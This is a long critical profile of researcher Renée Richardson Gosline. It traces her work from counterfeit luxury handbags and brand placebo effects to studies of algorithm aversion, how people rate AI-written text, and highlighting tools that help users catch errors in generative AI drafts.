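# Renée Richardson Gosline's career: from brands and status to AI and human judgment

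## Harvard, advertising and a doctorate on counterfeit luxury goods (to 2009)

Renée Richardson Gosline studies how technology, and lately AI, affects human judgement. Her MIT Sloan faculty page, *Renee Richardson Gosline*, lists her as a research scientist and senior lecturer (a teaching post, not a tenure-track professorship) at the MIT Sloan School of Management. She also heads the Human-First AI group at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research centre, according to the page. Before turning to AI, she worked at an advertising agency and a luxury-goods group and wrote a doctorate on fake handbags. The handbag research already dealt with how people can feel sure of a judgement without good grounds for it, a problem that recurs with AI.

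### Training and first jobs

All of Gosline's degrees are from Harvard University. In *Best Prof*, a profile for the business-school magazine Poets & Quants, Carter (2011) says her interest in research began with her undergraduate senior thesis at Harvard College. The thesis won an award as the best of its year, according to *Dr. Renee Gosline*, Penguin Hall's account of a talk she gave at the school.

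She worked in advertising and marketing for several years before starting a doctorate. At the agency Leo Burnett, she was a planner, who works out what consumers think of a client's product, and an account supervisor, who looks after the client. She was also a brand management associate at LVMH Moët Hennessy Louis Vuitton, the French luxury group that owns Louis Vuitton. According to Carter, the work left her curious about how consumers behave and how managers decide. Her later research included fake Louis Vuitton bags.

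Back at Harvard, she took a master's degree in sociology and then a doctorate at Harvard Business School. Analysis Group's *Renée Richardson Gosline*, an expert profile from a consulting firm, lists the doctorate as a PhD in business administration and marketing. The Conversation's *Renée Richardson Gosline* lists only "a Doctorate from the Harvard Business School", which could also mean a Doctor of Business Administration. Her thesis dates from 2009, the year she joined MIT. Its full title is "The Real Value of Fakes: Dynamic Symbolic Boundaries in Socially Embedded Consumption", according to Coursalytics' *Renee Richardson Gosline*, a copy of an older MIT biography.

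### What a fake can test

That title draws on two ideas from sociology. At the end of the nineteenth century, Thorstein Veblen introduced the term "conspicuous consumption" for buying expensive things to display social standing. He argued that the high price is part of what the buyer wants, because people who cannot afford the object cannot make the same display.

A symbolic boundary is a distinction people draw between groups through taste, dress or possessions. One of the leading writers on the subject is the sociologist Michèle Lamont, a professor at Harvard since 2003, according to her curriculum vitae. Her research deals with how people use culture to create and maintain boundaries between categories of people, according to the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' page *Michèle Lamont*. The idea adds an audience to Veblen's account. A handbag marks its carrier as belonging to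 a group only as long as other people accept the claim, and some of them check it. Gosline pointed to a Facebook page, which she called "a public shaming ritual", where members posted photographs of strangers with Louis Vuitton bags they judged to be fake from the rest of the outfit.

The buyer of a genuine luxury bag pays for the leather and stitching, and also to pass as the sort of person who carries such a bag. An observer can't tell from the purchase how much she spends on each, but counterfeits help separate the two. A good copy looks the same but has a different social meaning, since exposure would embarrass its owner. If people cared only about the look, they would buy the copy at a fraction of the price, so anything more they will pay for the genuine bag must be for something else. The comparison is imperfect because many copies are also worse bags, which affects everything Gosline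 found.

In *The real thing?*, an MIT News article on Gosline's early findings, Harvard Business School marketing professor Rohit Deshpandé said that companies had neglected the question and scholars had ignored it. His assessment was generous to Gosline, a graduate of his own school, because Wilcox, Kim and Sen also looked for social motives behind the purchase of fakes in *Why do consumers buy counterfeit luxury brands*, published the same year. They agreed with Deshpandé, however, that nobody yet clearly understood those motives.

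### Purse parties

For her thesis, Gosline went to "purse parties", where women buy fake designer handbags in somebody's home, much as they would at a Tupperware party. *Purse Parties* (2017), a later study based on long interviews with 28 women, credits her 2009 work with introducing the concept to the academic literature. Gosline's subjects were upper-middle-class suburban women who knew the bags were fakes. In MediaPost's *Counterfeit labels good for luxury brands*, she describes following the attitudes of 112 of them over time. Most prided themselves on their sense of priorities and said at the start that they had no intention of paying for the real thing.

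Many of the women who had at first found the distinction between real and fake bags a little silly came to make it themselves. Gosline described how this happened in an article for Forbes, which the fashion blog post *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2015) quotes at length. As the women learned more about the brands, they began going into shops to look at genuine bags, which they had never done before the parties, and noticed how poor their own bags were. They also felt obliged to tell other people that their bags were fakes, and this conflicted with their view of themselves as honest. If the bag was fake, they wondered, "what does that say about me?" The word "dynamic" in the thesis title presumably refers to this change in attitude.

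Gosline called the process a placebo. In *Look the part when you fake it* (2009), a Bloomberg story about her work carried by Business Standard, she said that people were growing attached to the real brand "even though they never possessed it at all", which implies that fakes help advertise it.

Gosline's most widely reported finding was that 46 per cent of people who had knowingly bought fakes bought the authentic version of the same product within two years. MIT News took the figure from a working paper that shared its main title with the thesis. Accounts differ on the details. MIT News reported that Gosline interviewed hundreds of consumers, while Business Standard gave 100 consumers and a period of two and a half years. Slate, describing the doctoral research, put the share at more than half. With a sample of about 100, the margin of error on 46 per cent is roughly ten percentage points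 either way, so these differences do little to change the overall finding that about half of the women later bought the real product.

The effect of the counterfeits is the difference between 46 per cent and the share of similar women who would have bought a real bag in those two years without the fakes. Gosline's figures don't include that share, because they cover only people who had bought fakes. If it were 10 per cent, the purse parties would have turned about a third of their guests into customers of the real brands, but if it were 40 per cent, the parties would have had almost no effect.

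There are ordinary reasons to think it might be high. Women who spend an evening looking at handbags probably like handbags. When the economics blog Marginal Revolution covered the finding in *Upward mobility* (2009), one reader suggested that the buyers had wanted the real bag all along, bought a copy because it was what they could afford, and bought the real one once they earned more. Gosline's best reply is that most of her subjects had said they did not want the real bags. This gives her some support, but what a woman says about a $1,300 purse in front of friends who admire good sense is weak evidence of what she would like to own. Another reader described an experience that supported Gosline's view. This reader had no interest in luxury goods until a trip to China, where seeing cheap copies taught them to notice the differences.

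People who buy a genuine luxury item may not give up fakes. Slate described the women as abandoning their counterfeits, but Amaral and Loken (2016), who cite Gosline on purse parties, point out that upper-middle-class consumers may own both real and fake luxury goods and use them interchangeably. This matters for a brand's accounts, because a customer who buys one authentic bag and keeps buying copies has only partly traded up.

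The economist Yi Qian, then at Northwestern University, produced better evidence on cause in a study that Slate discussed alongside Gosline's. If real and fake bags sell well at the same time, the fakes may be advertising the brand, or the brand may be in fashion. Qian needed a rise in counterfeiting that had nothing to do with fashion, and she found one in China in the mid-1990s. After a run of scandals over contaminated food, bogus medicines and exploding fuel cans, the responsible agency moved its inspectors elsewhere and cut its budget for overseeing footwear from 160 million yuan in 1994 to just over 40 million the next year. Qian estimated that the output of fakes rose nearly a hundredfold within two years. She compared sales across 31 brands, allowing for China's economic boom, and found that sales of their cheap lines fell steeply while sales of their most expensive lines rose.

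This fits Gosline's claim that fakes can help a luxury brand, but it does not establish her mechanism. Qian studied shoe sales and did not follow individual buyers. The manufacturers had also responded to the copies by using more expensive leather and better machinery for their top lines, which could account for some of the rise. Recent experiments suggest another mechanism, which does not require anyone to grow attached to a fake. USI's *New publication* (2025) summarises a paper in which Léna Pellandini-Simányi and Adam Hayes found signs that moderate doubt about authenticity in the second-hand market sends shoppers to the brand's own shops, where they can be certain the goods are genuine.

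### The bag and the person carrying it

The women at the purse parties traded up to genuine bags even though other people could not necessarily tell their fakes from the real thing. In a second working paper from 2009, "Rethinking Brand Contamination", Gosline argued that people think they can spot a fake because they look at the person carrying it, which may help to explain why the women traded up.

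She showed consumers two dozen photographs of high-end handbags, some authentic and some counterfeit. In half of the pictures the bag sat alone on a shelf, and in the other half a person held it in public. The participants, 100 owners of luxury handbags by Business Standard's count, rated their confidence in telling real from fake on a scale up to 7 and named a price they would pay. They had also answered both questions before seeing any pictures, when the price was for a bag they could take to be genuine. MIT News gives these averages for the owners of authentic goods:

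| | Confidence (out of 7) | Price offered |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pictures | 6.2 | $786 |
| Bags alone on a shelf | 3.1 | $403 |
| Bags carried by people | 6.1 | $783 |

Both numbers fell by half when the person was removed and returned almost exactly to their original levels when the person was put back. Gosline concluded from the participants' comments that they judged a bag by how well the person carrying it matched their idea of who owns such a bag.

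These figures are what participants said they would pay. Nobody actually paid $783, and people tend to spend imaginary money more freely than their own. The same participants also answered at every stage, so by the time they saw bags on people's arms, they had already given a figure near $786 and may have returned to it to be consistent.

It is less clear whether the shoppers' judgements became more accurate as their confidence grew. Business Standard reported that they distinguished real bags from fakes more accurately when they had social cues, but gave no rate of correct answers with or without them. MIT News wrote only about confidence. But Gosline told Bloomberg that high-status people are "far more able to get away with a fake". If so, shoppers would tend to accept a fake carried by someone who looks rich and suspect a real bag carried by someone who looks poor. Accuracy would then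 improve only if the photographs Gosline chose mostly paired real bags with rich-looking people.

The prices participants offered support the same conclusion. If they had spotted the fakes among the carried bags, they should have offered very little for them, pulling the average well below the price of a genuine bag. The average stayed close to that price, so unless few of the carried bags were fake, participants seem to have accepted nearly all of them as genuine.

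Gosline saw the doubling in price as a measure of Veblen's idea. People would pay $783 for a bag in use and $403 for a bag on a shelf, so she reasoned that up to half of its value came from social cachet and that a luxury firm could divide its spending between image and workmanship accordingly. She also thought the industry could take some comfort, because shoppers who believe they can spot a fake by looking at its owner have a reason to keep paying for the original.

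A reader who commented below the MIT News article suggested another explanation, that a person's appearance is evidence about the bag they carry. A well-dressed carrier makes it more likely that the bag is genuine and therefore well made, so even someone who cared only about quality would offer more for it. Similarly, most people would hesitate to buy expensive jewellery in a shabby shop because they would wonder whether it was fake or stolen, but would pay full price at a reputable jeweller's without any thought of impressing the neighbours.

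Doubt about authenticity can account for the whole gap between shelf and street, without any taste for status. Suppose a participant values a genuine bag at $786 and a fake at nothing, and thinks the pictured bag has a probability *p* of being genuine. She should then offer *p* × $786. An offer of $403 implies a *p* of 0.51, or about even odds, and an offer of $783 implies near certainty. The opening question also supports this explanation, since participants offered as much for a genuine bag with nobody in view as they later offered for one on somebody's arm.

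Status may still explain why genuineness is worth $786 when a copy looks much the same. Some of that sum pays for stitching that holds, as the women at the purse parties found out. To isolate the part due to status, Gosline would have had to show people bags guaranteed to be authentic, some alone and some in use, and see whether the price was still higher when a person was shown with the bag.

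## From brand research to technology at MIT, 2009 to 2020

Gosline joined MIT Sloan in 2009 as an assistant professor of marketing and taught a course on branding. When Carter profiled her in February 2011, she was still working mainly on brands as symbols of social status. She later held the Zenon Zannetos (1955) Career Development chair, a named post for junior faculty, and still had it in October 2015, according to MIT Black History's *Renee R. Gosline at ALC, 2015* (2015), a short notice of her talk. Stern Strategy Group, her speaking agency, lists a recording from that year under the title "Assistant Professor".

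By the summer of 2017, Gosline had probably become a senior lecturer at MIT Sloan and a principal research scientist at the Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE). The Boston radio station WBUR lists both titles on her contributor page, beside a portrait filed under July 2017, but it could have edited the text later.

As an assistant professor, Gosline named two lines of research, according to The Conversation: how associations of status bias people's choices and performance, and how technology affects choice and behaviour. The second had begun by 2011, when she, Jeffrey Lee and Breagin Riley had a conference paper on how expectations affect the value people place on advice in social networks, according to the older MIT Sloan biography.

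### When a good brand makes people do worse

A sugar pill can relieve pain because the patient expects it to, and brands can apparently work similarly. In *Performance brand placebos*, Garvey, Germann and Bolton ran five field and laboratory studies in which people did better with a product from a brand known for performance, for reasons unrelated to how the product worked. Golfers, for example, putted better with a putter with the Nike name on it. The users credited themselves for the improvement.

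Banker, Gosline and Lee found in *Reversing the Placebo* (2020) that the effect can reverse when the brand provides training. A good putter helps a golfer while she plays, but after a putting lesson she has to play without the teacher, and if the teacher was famous she may feel that she ought to play well. The researchers call the first relationship "brand-as-servant" and the second "brand-as-master". They expected the second to raise people's standards for themselves, making them anxious and so lowering their scores.

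To check that people see brands in these two roles, the researchers asked 140 students to imagine buying a Nike putter and then a Nike putting lesson, or the reverse. The students saw Nike more as a servant with the putter and more as a master with the lesson. But the researchers measured the master role by asking whether Nike was "acting like a coach", which is close to describing a lesson. Banker and colleagues report similar answers when they used the word "master".

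In the first of three experiments, 134 people at an American university played a brain-training computer game. Shapes appeared one after another, and the player decided whether each matched the shape two places back. Half of the participants learned that NASA had developed the game and saw its logo above and below the shapes, while the others played it with no brand. Everyone then took an unbranded test of 24 Raven's matrices, IQ-test puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern.

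The second experiment taught people Na'vi, the language from the film *Avatar*, which they were unlikely to know already. The researchers recruited 128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone got the same videos and vocabulary lessons, under the name of either MIT or the University of Phoenix, which a separate group had rated as much less effective than MIT. Both groups saw a logo, so the presence of a brand could not explain a difference between them. The researchers also presented the tutorial at either a full or a discounted price, but the price made no difference.

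In the third, 282 people from the United States and Canada watched videos about compound interest, present value and rates of return. They then answered twelve questions that the researchers described as practice for the CFA exam, a qualification for financial analysts. One group saw the logo of the investment bank Goldman Sachs on the videos and another saw no brand. In all three experiments the group with the more impressive teacher did worse:

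| Test | After high-status training | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (24 questions) | 16.70 (NASA) | 19.39 (no brand) |
| Na'vi translation (17 questions) | 10.42 (MIT) | 12.25 (University of Phoenix) |
| Financial analysis (12 questions) | 2.11 (Goldman Sachs) | 2.88 (no brand) |

The finance experiment had a third group, who watched the unbranded videos but took the test with an online calculator that carried the Goldman Sachs logo. They averaged 3.60, significantly higher than the 2.88 averaged by people who used the same calculator without the logo. So the same brand lowered scores when it was on the lessons and raised them when it was on the calculator. This is good evidence that the brand's role matters, because a general dislike of Goldman Sachs, or distraction by its logo, should have lowered scores in both branded groups. The researchers didn't test the branded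 lessons and branded calculator together. They expected the two effects to cancel out.

The evidence for anxiety as the cause is weaker. In the second and third experiments, participants rated how high the standards were and how much the task had intimidated them. Banker and colleagues found a statistically significant path from the brand to high standards, then to anxiety, then to a lower score. However, participants gave these ratings after the test, and someone who has just struggled with a test is likely to call it intimidating. The estimated effect through this path is also small. It is 0.094 in the Na'vi experiment, and if that is measured in test questions, it accounts for about a twentieth of the gap between the MIT and Phoenix groups.

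It also isn't clear that the people with the famous teachers felt worse about themselves. The MIT group felt better prepared than the Phoenix group and still scored lower. In a further study, the Goldman Sachs training raised people's self-esteem and their belief in their own ability just before the test. Someone can feel well prepared and still find the standards frightening, but complacency seems an equally natural explanation for the lower scores. The researchers checked for something like it in the finance experiment, where the effect was strongest among people who were already good at financial analysis. These people did not put in less effort or take less responsibility for their results, which counts against complacency.

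Gosline's MIT Sloan page now lists "how technology affects performance via placebo effects" among her subjects, which presumably refers to this study. The older biography described the subject as brand status and placebo effects. That description fits the experiments better because they varied only the brand, although they all took place on computers.

### Diamonds from a laboratory

Gosline had used counterfeit handbags to study how two objects can look the same but mean different things. She returned to this problem in a chapter on laboratory-grown diamonds, written with Jaekyung Ha and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan for *Advances in Group Processes*, edited by Thye and Lawler (2018). A laboratory-grown diamond has the same chemical, physical and optical properties as a mined one and costs less, so unlike a fake bag, it is not a worse product. Yet in 2010 laboratory-grown stones made up only about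 0.01 per cent of American gem diamond sales by volume.

The three researchers attributed this to the ritual of proposing. A man who proposes with a ring is showing that he is committed and knows how these things are done. Nobody made a rule that the diamond must come from a mine, because until recently there was no alternative. But he can't be sure that his girlfriend or her family won't treat it as a rule. With so much at stake, he chooses a mined diamond, even if he sees nothing wrong with a laboratory one.

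To test this, they asked 642 people online to advise a friend who was buying diamond jewellery for his girlfriend, either as a gift or for an engagement. He could buy a mined diamond or, for the same money, a larger one made in a laboratory. About 44 per cent recommended the mined diamond for the engagement and 39 per cent for the gift, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then looked at subgroups and found a clear difference among the 161 married women. In that group, 59 per cent recommended the mined diamond for an engagement and 40 per cent for a gift.

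A second experiment, with 82 MBA students, again found no significant effect in the whole sample, but this time there was one among women, whether or not they were married. Women in the engagement condition also perceived more risk that an unsatisfactory present would cause problems in the couple's relationship, which fits the theory. But the experiment had only 41 women, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance. These results give limited support to the plausible idea that ritual makes people conservative about diamonds.

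### Who tells the story

Gosline's second line of research, on technology, was at first mostly about social media. In *The Power of Consumer Stories in Digital Marketing*, Urban, Gosline and Lee (2017) asked whether a story about a brand is more persuasive when a customer tells it. They ran three experiments with more than 3,800 people, two for BMW and one for the Japanese bank Suruga. In one of the videos they used, a man reminisced about the BMW his parents bought the month he was born, which he called his "twin".

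Participants gave their opinion of the brand before and after the video. On average, their willingness to consider buying from it rose by 32 per cent, while their trust in it and sense of personal connection to it rose by only about 4 per cent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Stories that people attributed to a customer, or to a customer and the company together, worked better than stories from the company alone. The researchers had expected the customer's story to do best. They concluded that people also valued the legitimacy of a company's label, so a firm could put customers' stories on its pages without losing the benefit.

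BMW and Suruga helped pay for the research, and BMW built a campaign on the results. The experiments measured what people said soon after watching a video, not whether they later bought a car or took out a mortgage. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Building the Brand Together* (Gosline, 2016), a set of slides from December 2016, gives an average gain of 20 per cent across more than 10,000 respondents and includes a third company, General Motors. If she was measuring the same thing, the experiments that the article left out must have had weaker results.

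### The outsourced mind

The slides also show Gosline's interest moving from brands towards the technology people use to make choices. "Choice is mediated by technology", she wrote, and she asked which "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, companies could build into internet-connected household devices. At this point she treated nudges mainly as an opportunity to improve the customer's experience.

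She was more doubtful in a 2017 essay for WBUR, "Artificial Intelligence Will Soon Shop For You — But Is That A Good Thing?" She imagined armies of robots recognising shoppers by their retinas and fitting the sales pitch to each person's tastes and budget. MIT News quotes her main point, that people hand decisions to technology "based on the assumption that it will improve your performance".

That assumption was also the subject of "The Outsourced Mind", her TEDx talk of August 2017. According to the abstract from Suffolk University (2017), where she gave the talk, people can no longer remember phone numbers without their phones and have difficulty driving without the navigation app Waze. Gosline argued that the choice to rely on technology was becoming more and more automatic. She wanted her audience to ask when they assumed that technology was more rational than they were, and how this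 affected what they expected of themselves. Her own finance experiment complicates the argument a little. People did better with a calculator simply because it had an impressive name on it, so faith in a tool can apparently improve people's work even when the tool is no better.

According to UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline said years later in an interview at a business forum in Sydney that her research on the subject began when, as a new mother, she noticed that devices such as a smart baby monitor were changing her behavior. She was already studying advice on social networks in 2011, so this experience may explain why she became interested in dependence on technology in particular.

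### Who prefers an algorithm

By 2019 Gosline was running experiments on AI advice with Heather Yang, a doctoral student. She presented the first results at the IDE's annual conference, as Stackpole (2019) reported that June in *AI Ain't for Everyone*. Participants had to choose between a human and a bot in several imaginary situations involving investment portfolio advice, health and hiring.

Gosline and Yang found that 62 per cent of participants leaned towards algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's. They thought humans were generally more capable, empathic and responsive. Those with the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, said programmers could make an algorithm give fair and logical answers. These attitudes date from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and few participants could have had much experience of a bot that gave good advice on all these subjects.

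The researchers also used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, to learn what sort of person chooses the bot. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The test measures whether a person tends to rely on fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1, or slow, deliberate thinking, which they call System 2.

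Gosline and Yang found that the more participants relied on careful, System 2 thinking, the more they favoured algorithms. Gosline told the conference that she did not yet know why. Stackpole reported that demographics, confidence in the subject and past experience with AI did not predict the preference. However, people who are good with numbers also score higher on the test, and they may simply be more comfortable with anything that calculates.

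Gosline worried about what this could mean for inequality. People who rely on System 2 tend to do well in their careers, so they often make decisions that affect others. "These are powerful people," she said, and if they rely on biased algorithms, the bias could spread through their decisions. Her team was still investigating whether they were more vulnerable to biased algorithms. People may be right to prefer an algorithm, since it may give better advice. Choices between an imaginary adviser and an imaginary bot also don't show whether people would notice when the bot was wrong. Gosline suggested that companies pair data scientists with behavioural scientists when they develop bots.

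She continued with the subject in November 2020 at an IDE seminar called "Who Seeks AI Advice?" and in a video that MIT released the next month. Her argument had changed little since the conference. According to MIT Sloan's *#MITSloanExperts Twitter chat*, the announcement of an online discussion that followed the video, companies were quickly developing bots to help customers choose, but people were slower to learn whom the bots helped and when.

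The video also covered whether people hand decisions to AI "when we are most vulnerable", according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Video* (2020). One result from the 2019 research suggests they may. Apart from cognitive style, self-rated social anxiety was the only trait associated with a preference for algorithms. People who doubted their ability to get along with others were more likely to choose the bot, perhaps because they could get advice without dealing with a person.

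## Experiments on trusting AI and catching its errors, from 2022

From 2022, Gosline's experiments dealt with what people do with an AI's advice or writing. People can reject good advice out of algorithm aversion or accept bad advice out of algorithm appreciation, and the same people may do both. According to National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), they often prefer a human's decision even when an AI performs better, yet readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants paid most for the algorithms' forecasts, although these were no better than the others, and kept overpaying after detailed feedback.

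People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, whatever they think of machines. Because of this tendency, called anchoring, an AI's draft can shape the final text even when the writer knows the draft may contain errors.

### Good and bad friction

Gosline proposed adding friction to the use of AI before the experiment that tested the idea. Friction is anything that makes a task slower or more laborious. She gave a talk called "In Praise of Friction" at SXSW, a technology and arts festival in Texas, on 17 March 2022, according to the festival's schedule. That June she published "Why AI Customer Journeys Need More Friction" in Harvard Business Review. Companies usually try to remove friction so that customers can choose quickly with System 1. According to *AI and Frictionless Fever*, a blog report of the talk by paradoxig, Gosline thought this was a poor strategy for AI, because AI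 systems learn from biased historical data and many of the executives who buy them have no idea how they work. A quick choice may then combine the machine's bias with the person's own.

She borrowed from physics the view that friction is neither good nor bad in itself. According to *Why you should consider good friction in your customer journeys*, MIT Sloan Executive Education's summary of the article, good friction gives customers more chances to make decisions and understand the consequences, for example by explaining how a company will use their data. Bad friction takes away their autonomy, typically by making an arrangement easy to enter but hard to leave. Gosline's example was WhatsApp, which became nearly impossible to use for people who refused its new terms of service. By her test, an extra screen could be good friction when a customer is about to sign a contract but bad friction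 when she is trying to cancel it.

The talk also described an experiment on blame. A man called Jerry made the same decision alone, after consulting another person, or after receiving an algorithm's advice. Paradoxig reported that participants held him less accountable when an algorithm was involved. The experiment didn't test how carefully people check an AI's advice, though they would have less reason to check it if they expected to escape blame.

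In 2022 Gosline was writing about friction mostly in terms of customers' consent and privacy. The idea has since become narrower. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines the term as "cognitive and procedural speed bumps intentionally added to workflows" to promote responsible and successful use of generative AI. Evidence that friction reduces errors does little to support the earlier argument, because an employer may want accurate reports without caring much about anyone's autonomy.

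### When people give up on an AI

The best-known account of algorithm aversion is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). It describes a driver who loses twenty minutes on a bad detour. She doesn't dwell on the mistake if she chose the route herself, but if her GPS chose it, she may stop trusting the GPS.

In their first study, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School predicted how well MBA students had done, using the students' application data. First, some saw how well a statistical model predicted the results of fifteen students, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus, $1 for each close prediction out of ten, would depend on the model's predictions or their own. Across five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat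 a human.

Gosline and Yunhao Zhang, then a doctoral student at MIT, examined how much the size of an error affects aversion to AI. In their *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), participants learned about earlier errors by an AI and a human forecaster, then chose one of them to make statistical predictions. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. When both had made the same error, participants did not abandon the AI. This conflicts with what Dietvorst and colleagues' account implies, since it holds that people forgive a human more readily for the same mistake.

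What people compared the AI with also mattered. Suppose someone expects an AI's prediction to be wrong by 4 points and a human's by 10. If she learns that the AI was wrong by 7, it did worse than she expected but still better than she expects of a human, so she keeps using it. If it was wrong by 12, she switches to the human. Zhang and Gosline found this pattern and considered it quite rational. Their result doesn't explain why people in the 2015 studies rejected a model they had watched outperform a human. Perhaps people can easily compare two stated errors, but remember the worst predictions after watching fifteen of them.

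Later research also casts doubt on the 2015 account. Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, tested it on 221,000 decisions about insulin doses and found the opposite pattern. But people may still judge human and algorithmic forecasters by different standards. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of results and said they came from an AI, a human or a random device. A good record raised expectations most when people believed it was a human's. A simple comparison of accuracy doesn't easily explain this, unless people think human forecasters vary more in skill and so treat a good record as stronger evidence of it.

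### Who wrote the advertisement

In May 2023 Zhang and Gosline released a working paper on how people judge writing by AI. The journal version, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), compares GPT-4 with ten professional writers from a large consulting firm. They don't name the firm in the paper, but they thank Accenture for help in recruiting the writers and for financial support. The paper's formal funding statement reports no financial support.

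Each text was under 100 words and either advertised one of five products, including an air fryer and an electric bike, or promoted one of five worthy causes, such as recycling and washing hands. Each professional wrote one text alone and another with GPT-4's draft to edit or borrow from. GPT-4 wrote ten texts alone and ten after being given a professional's version. The researchers always used its first answer.

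They then paid 1,203 people online $1.50 each to rate ten texts, all produced by the same method. A third of the raters were told nothing about the writers. Another third were told about the four methods but not which one had produced their texts, and the rest were told which one. Raters imagined that they were the seller or campaigner, rated their satisfaction with each text from 1 to 7, and gave the most they would pay for it, up to $1,000. The prices below are converted from the average logarithms in the paper, and the changes compare raters who knew the source with those who were told nothing.

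| Writer | Satisfaction, source hidden | Change when known | Price, source hidden | Change when known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4.93 | +0.09 | $100 | +20% |
| Expert with GPT-4's draft | 4.95 | 0.00 | $98 | +11% |
| GPT-4 alone | 5.29 | −0.05 | $125 | −1% |
| GPT-4 with expert's draft | 5.23 | +0.08 | $128 | +13% |

Raters preferred the texts that GPT-4 wrote or finished. Knowing the source raised ratings of the experts' unaided work but had no statistically significant effect on the other three kinds. The paper's title reflects this finding that labelling helped the human work without clearly hurting the AI work. Labelling almost closed the gap in price, with the experts' work at about $120 and GPT-4's at $124, but closed less than half of the gap in satisfaction.

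The evidence that people favour human work is stronger than the evidence that they have nothing against AI. From the published figures, the true effect of the label on satisfaction with GPT-4's texts could lie between about −0.15 and +0.05, a range that easily includes a penalty as large as the experts' bonus of 0.09. The results also included one sign of aversion: raters who knew the source of campaign messages written by GPT-4 alone found them less persuasive (4.88 out of 7, compared with 5.07). That difference disappeared when Zhang and Gosline compared the informed raters with the partly informed group.

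Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues later found a larger effect of labels in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. Raters could not tell human and AI texts apart, but they favoured those labelled as human by a preference score of more than 30 per cent. Such a preference doesn't show whether people like humans or dislike AI.

Raters may also have been favouring experts rather than humans as such, since they knew that the writers came from one of the world's best consulting firms. Zhang and Gosline argue against this because merely telling people that such experts were among the possible writers did not raise ratings. But those raters couldn't tell whether an expert had written the text they were rating. Labelling a text as the work of an ordinary person would have been a better test.

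According to UNSW BusinessThink, Gosline has since described an experiment in which people rated work more highly when they knew humans had been involved in the AI process. If she meant the experiment discussed here, her claim is stronger than the results support, because the gains for the jointly written texts were not statistically significant. But the gain in satisfaction for GPT-4's revisions of expert drafts was almost as large as the gain for experts alone, so she may be right.

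The experts also gained surprisingly little from GPT-4's help. They started from drafts that scored 5.29 and handed in texts that scored 4.95, about what they achieved alone. The gap was smaller for product advertisements, where they kept more of GPT-4's wording. In this experiment, they would have done better by anchoring on the draft. With only ten texts of each kind, though, the result may partly reflect these particular writers.

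### Checking a highlighted draft

Anchoring is more dangerous when the draft contains false statements. Gosline and her colleagues studied that case at Accenture and reported the results in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. The participants were 140 of the firm's research professionals, according to Chakraborty's *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024). Each had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT's text and the prompt that produced it. They could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source as long as they cited it.

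The friction consisted of coloured highlighting. In an invented example, ChatGPT is given a prompt for a profile of a furniture retailer, covering its history, revenue and recent acquisitions. It writes fluent text that gives the opening year as 1987 instead of 1978 and omits the acquisitions. A participant in the control group sees plain text and has to notice both problems unaided. In the medium-friction group, the sentence with the date is highlighted in orange, which means it may be untrue, and a blue note under the text lists the acquisitions as missing. The participant looks up the firm's history, corrects the date and adds a sentence on the acquisitions. In the full-friction group, the participant sees the same marks, plus purple on every passage that matches the prompt and trusted sources.

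| | No highlighting | Medium friction | Full friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | not significant | 61% |

The control group also missed more errors than the groups with highlighting, 31 per cent more in the first summary and 10 per cent more in the second. The researchers preferred medium friction because it brought these gains without a statistically significant increase in the time taken. This is probably because orange and blue highlights mark text that needs fixing, while purple adds more highlighting to interpret but marks nothing that needs correcting.

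The extra time was not statistically significant, but there may still have been a real delay, because each group had only about 47 people. If the standard deviation of completion times was half the average, an experiment of this size would miss a real increase of 20 per cent about half the time. On a task that takes one to two hours without AI, that increase would be 12 to 24 minutes.

A bigger difficulty is whether friction caused the improvement. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline says that AI turns slow System 2 work such as writing into fast System 1 work, and that her team wanted to counter this. But highlighting also shows people where the mistakes are. A reader can follow an orange mark to a wrong date without thinking harder about the rest of the page, and the medium group improved without becoming clearly slower. The researchers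 also planted some errors without highlighting them, which could have answered this question. If the marks made people more careful in general, people should have caught more of the unhighlighted errors too, but the article gives no separate result for those.

Final submissions were 60 to 80 per cent identical to ChatGPT's text by a computer measure of similarity. The researchers took this as a sign of anchoring, which it may be, but people who are allowed to use a draft will also keep the parts that seem good enough. Similarity alone can't distinguish that from undue influence. A more informative test would compare the errors people kept with the errors they would have made without a draft.

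The evidence of overconfidence is also indirect. All three groups agreed about equally that they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for, although those with highlighting had caught more. Gosline concluded that people may overestimate their ability to find errors and that companies should build checks into the tools. But the highlighting had marked many of the errors for its users, so they could have been accurate in reporting that they had learned little. To show overconfidence, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how many errors they thought they had caught and compare the answers with their scores.

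### Friction in ordinary use

Accenture supplied the participants and developed the tool, and its chief responsible AI officer, Chakraborty, co-wrote the article. People who check facts for a living may use highlighting better than most, and they may take more care when their employer is running the study. The tool was also partly hypothetical, since people helped to produce the highlights, and software working alone would probably make more mistakes.

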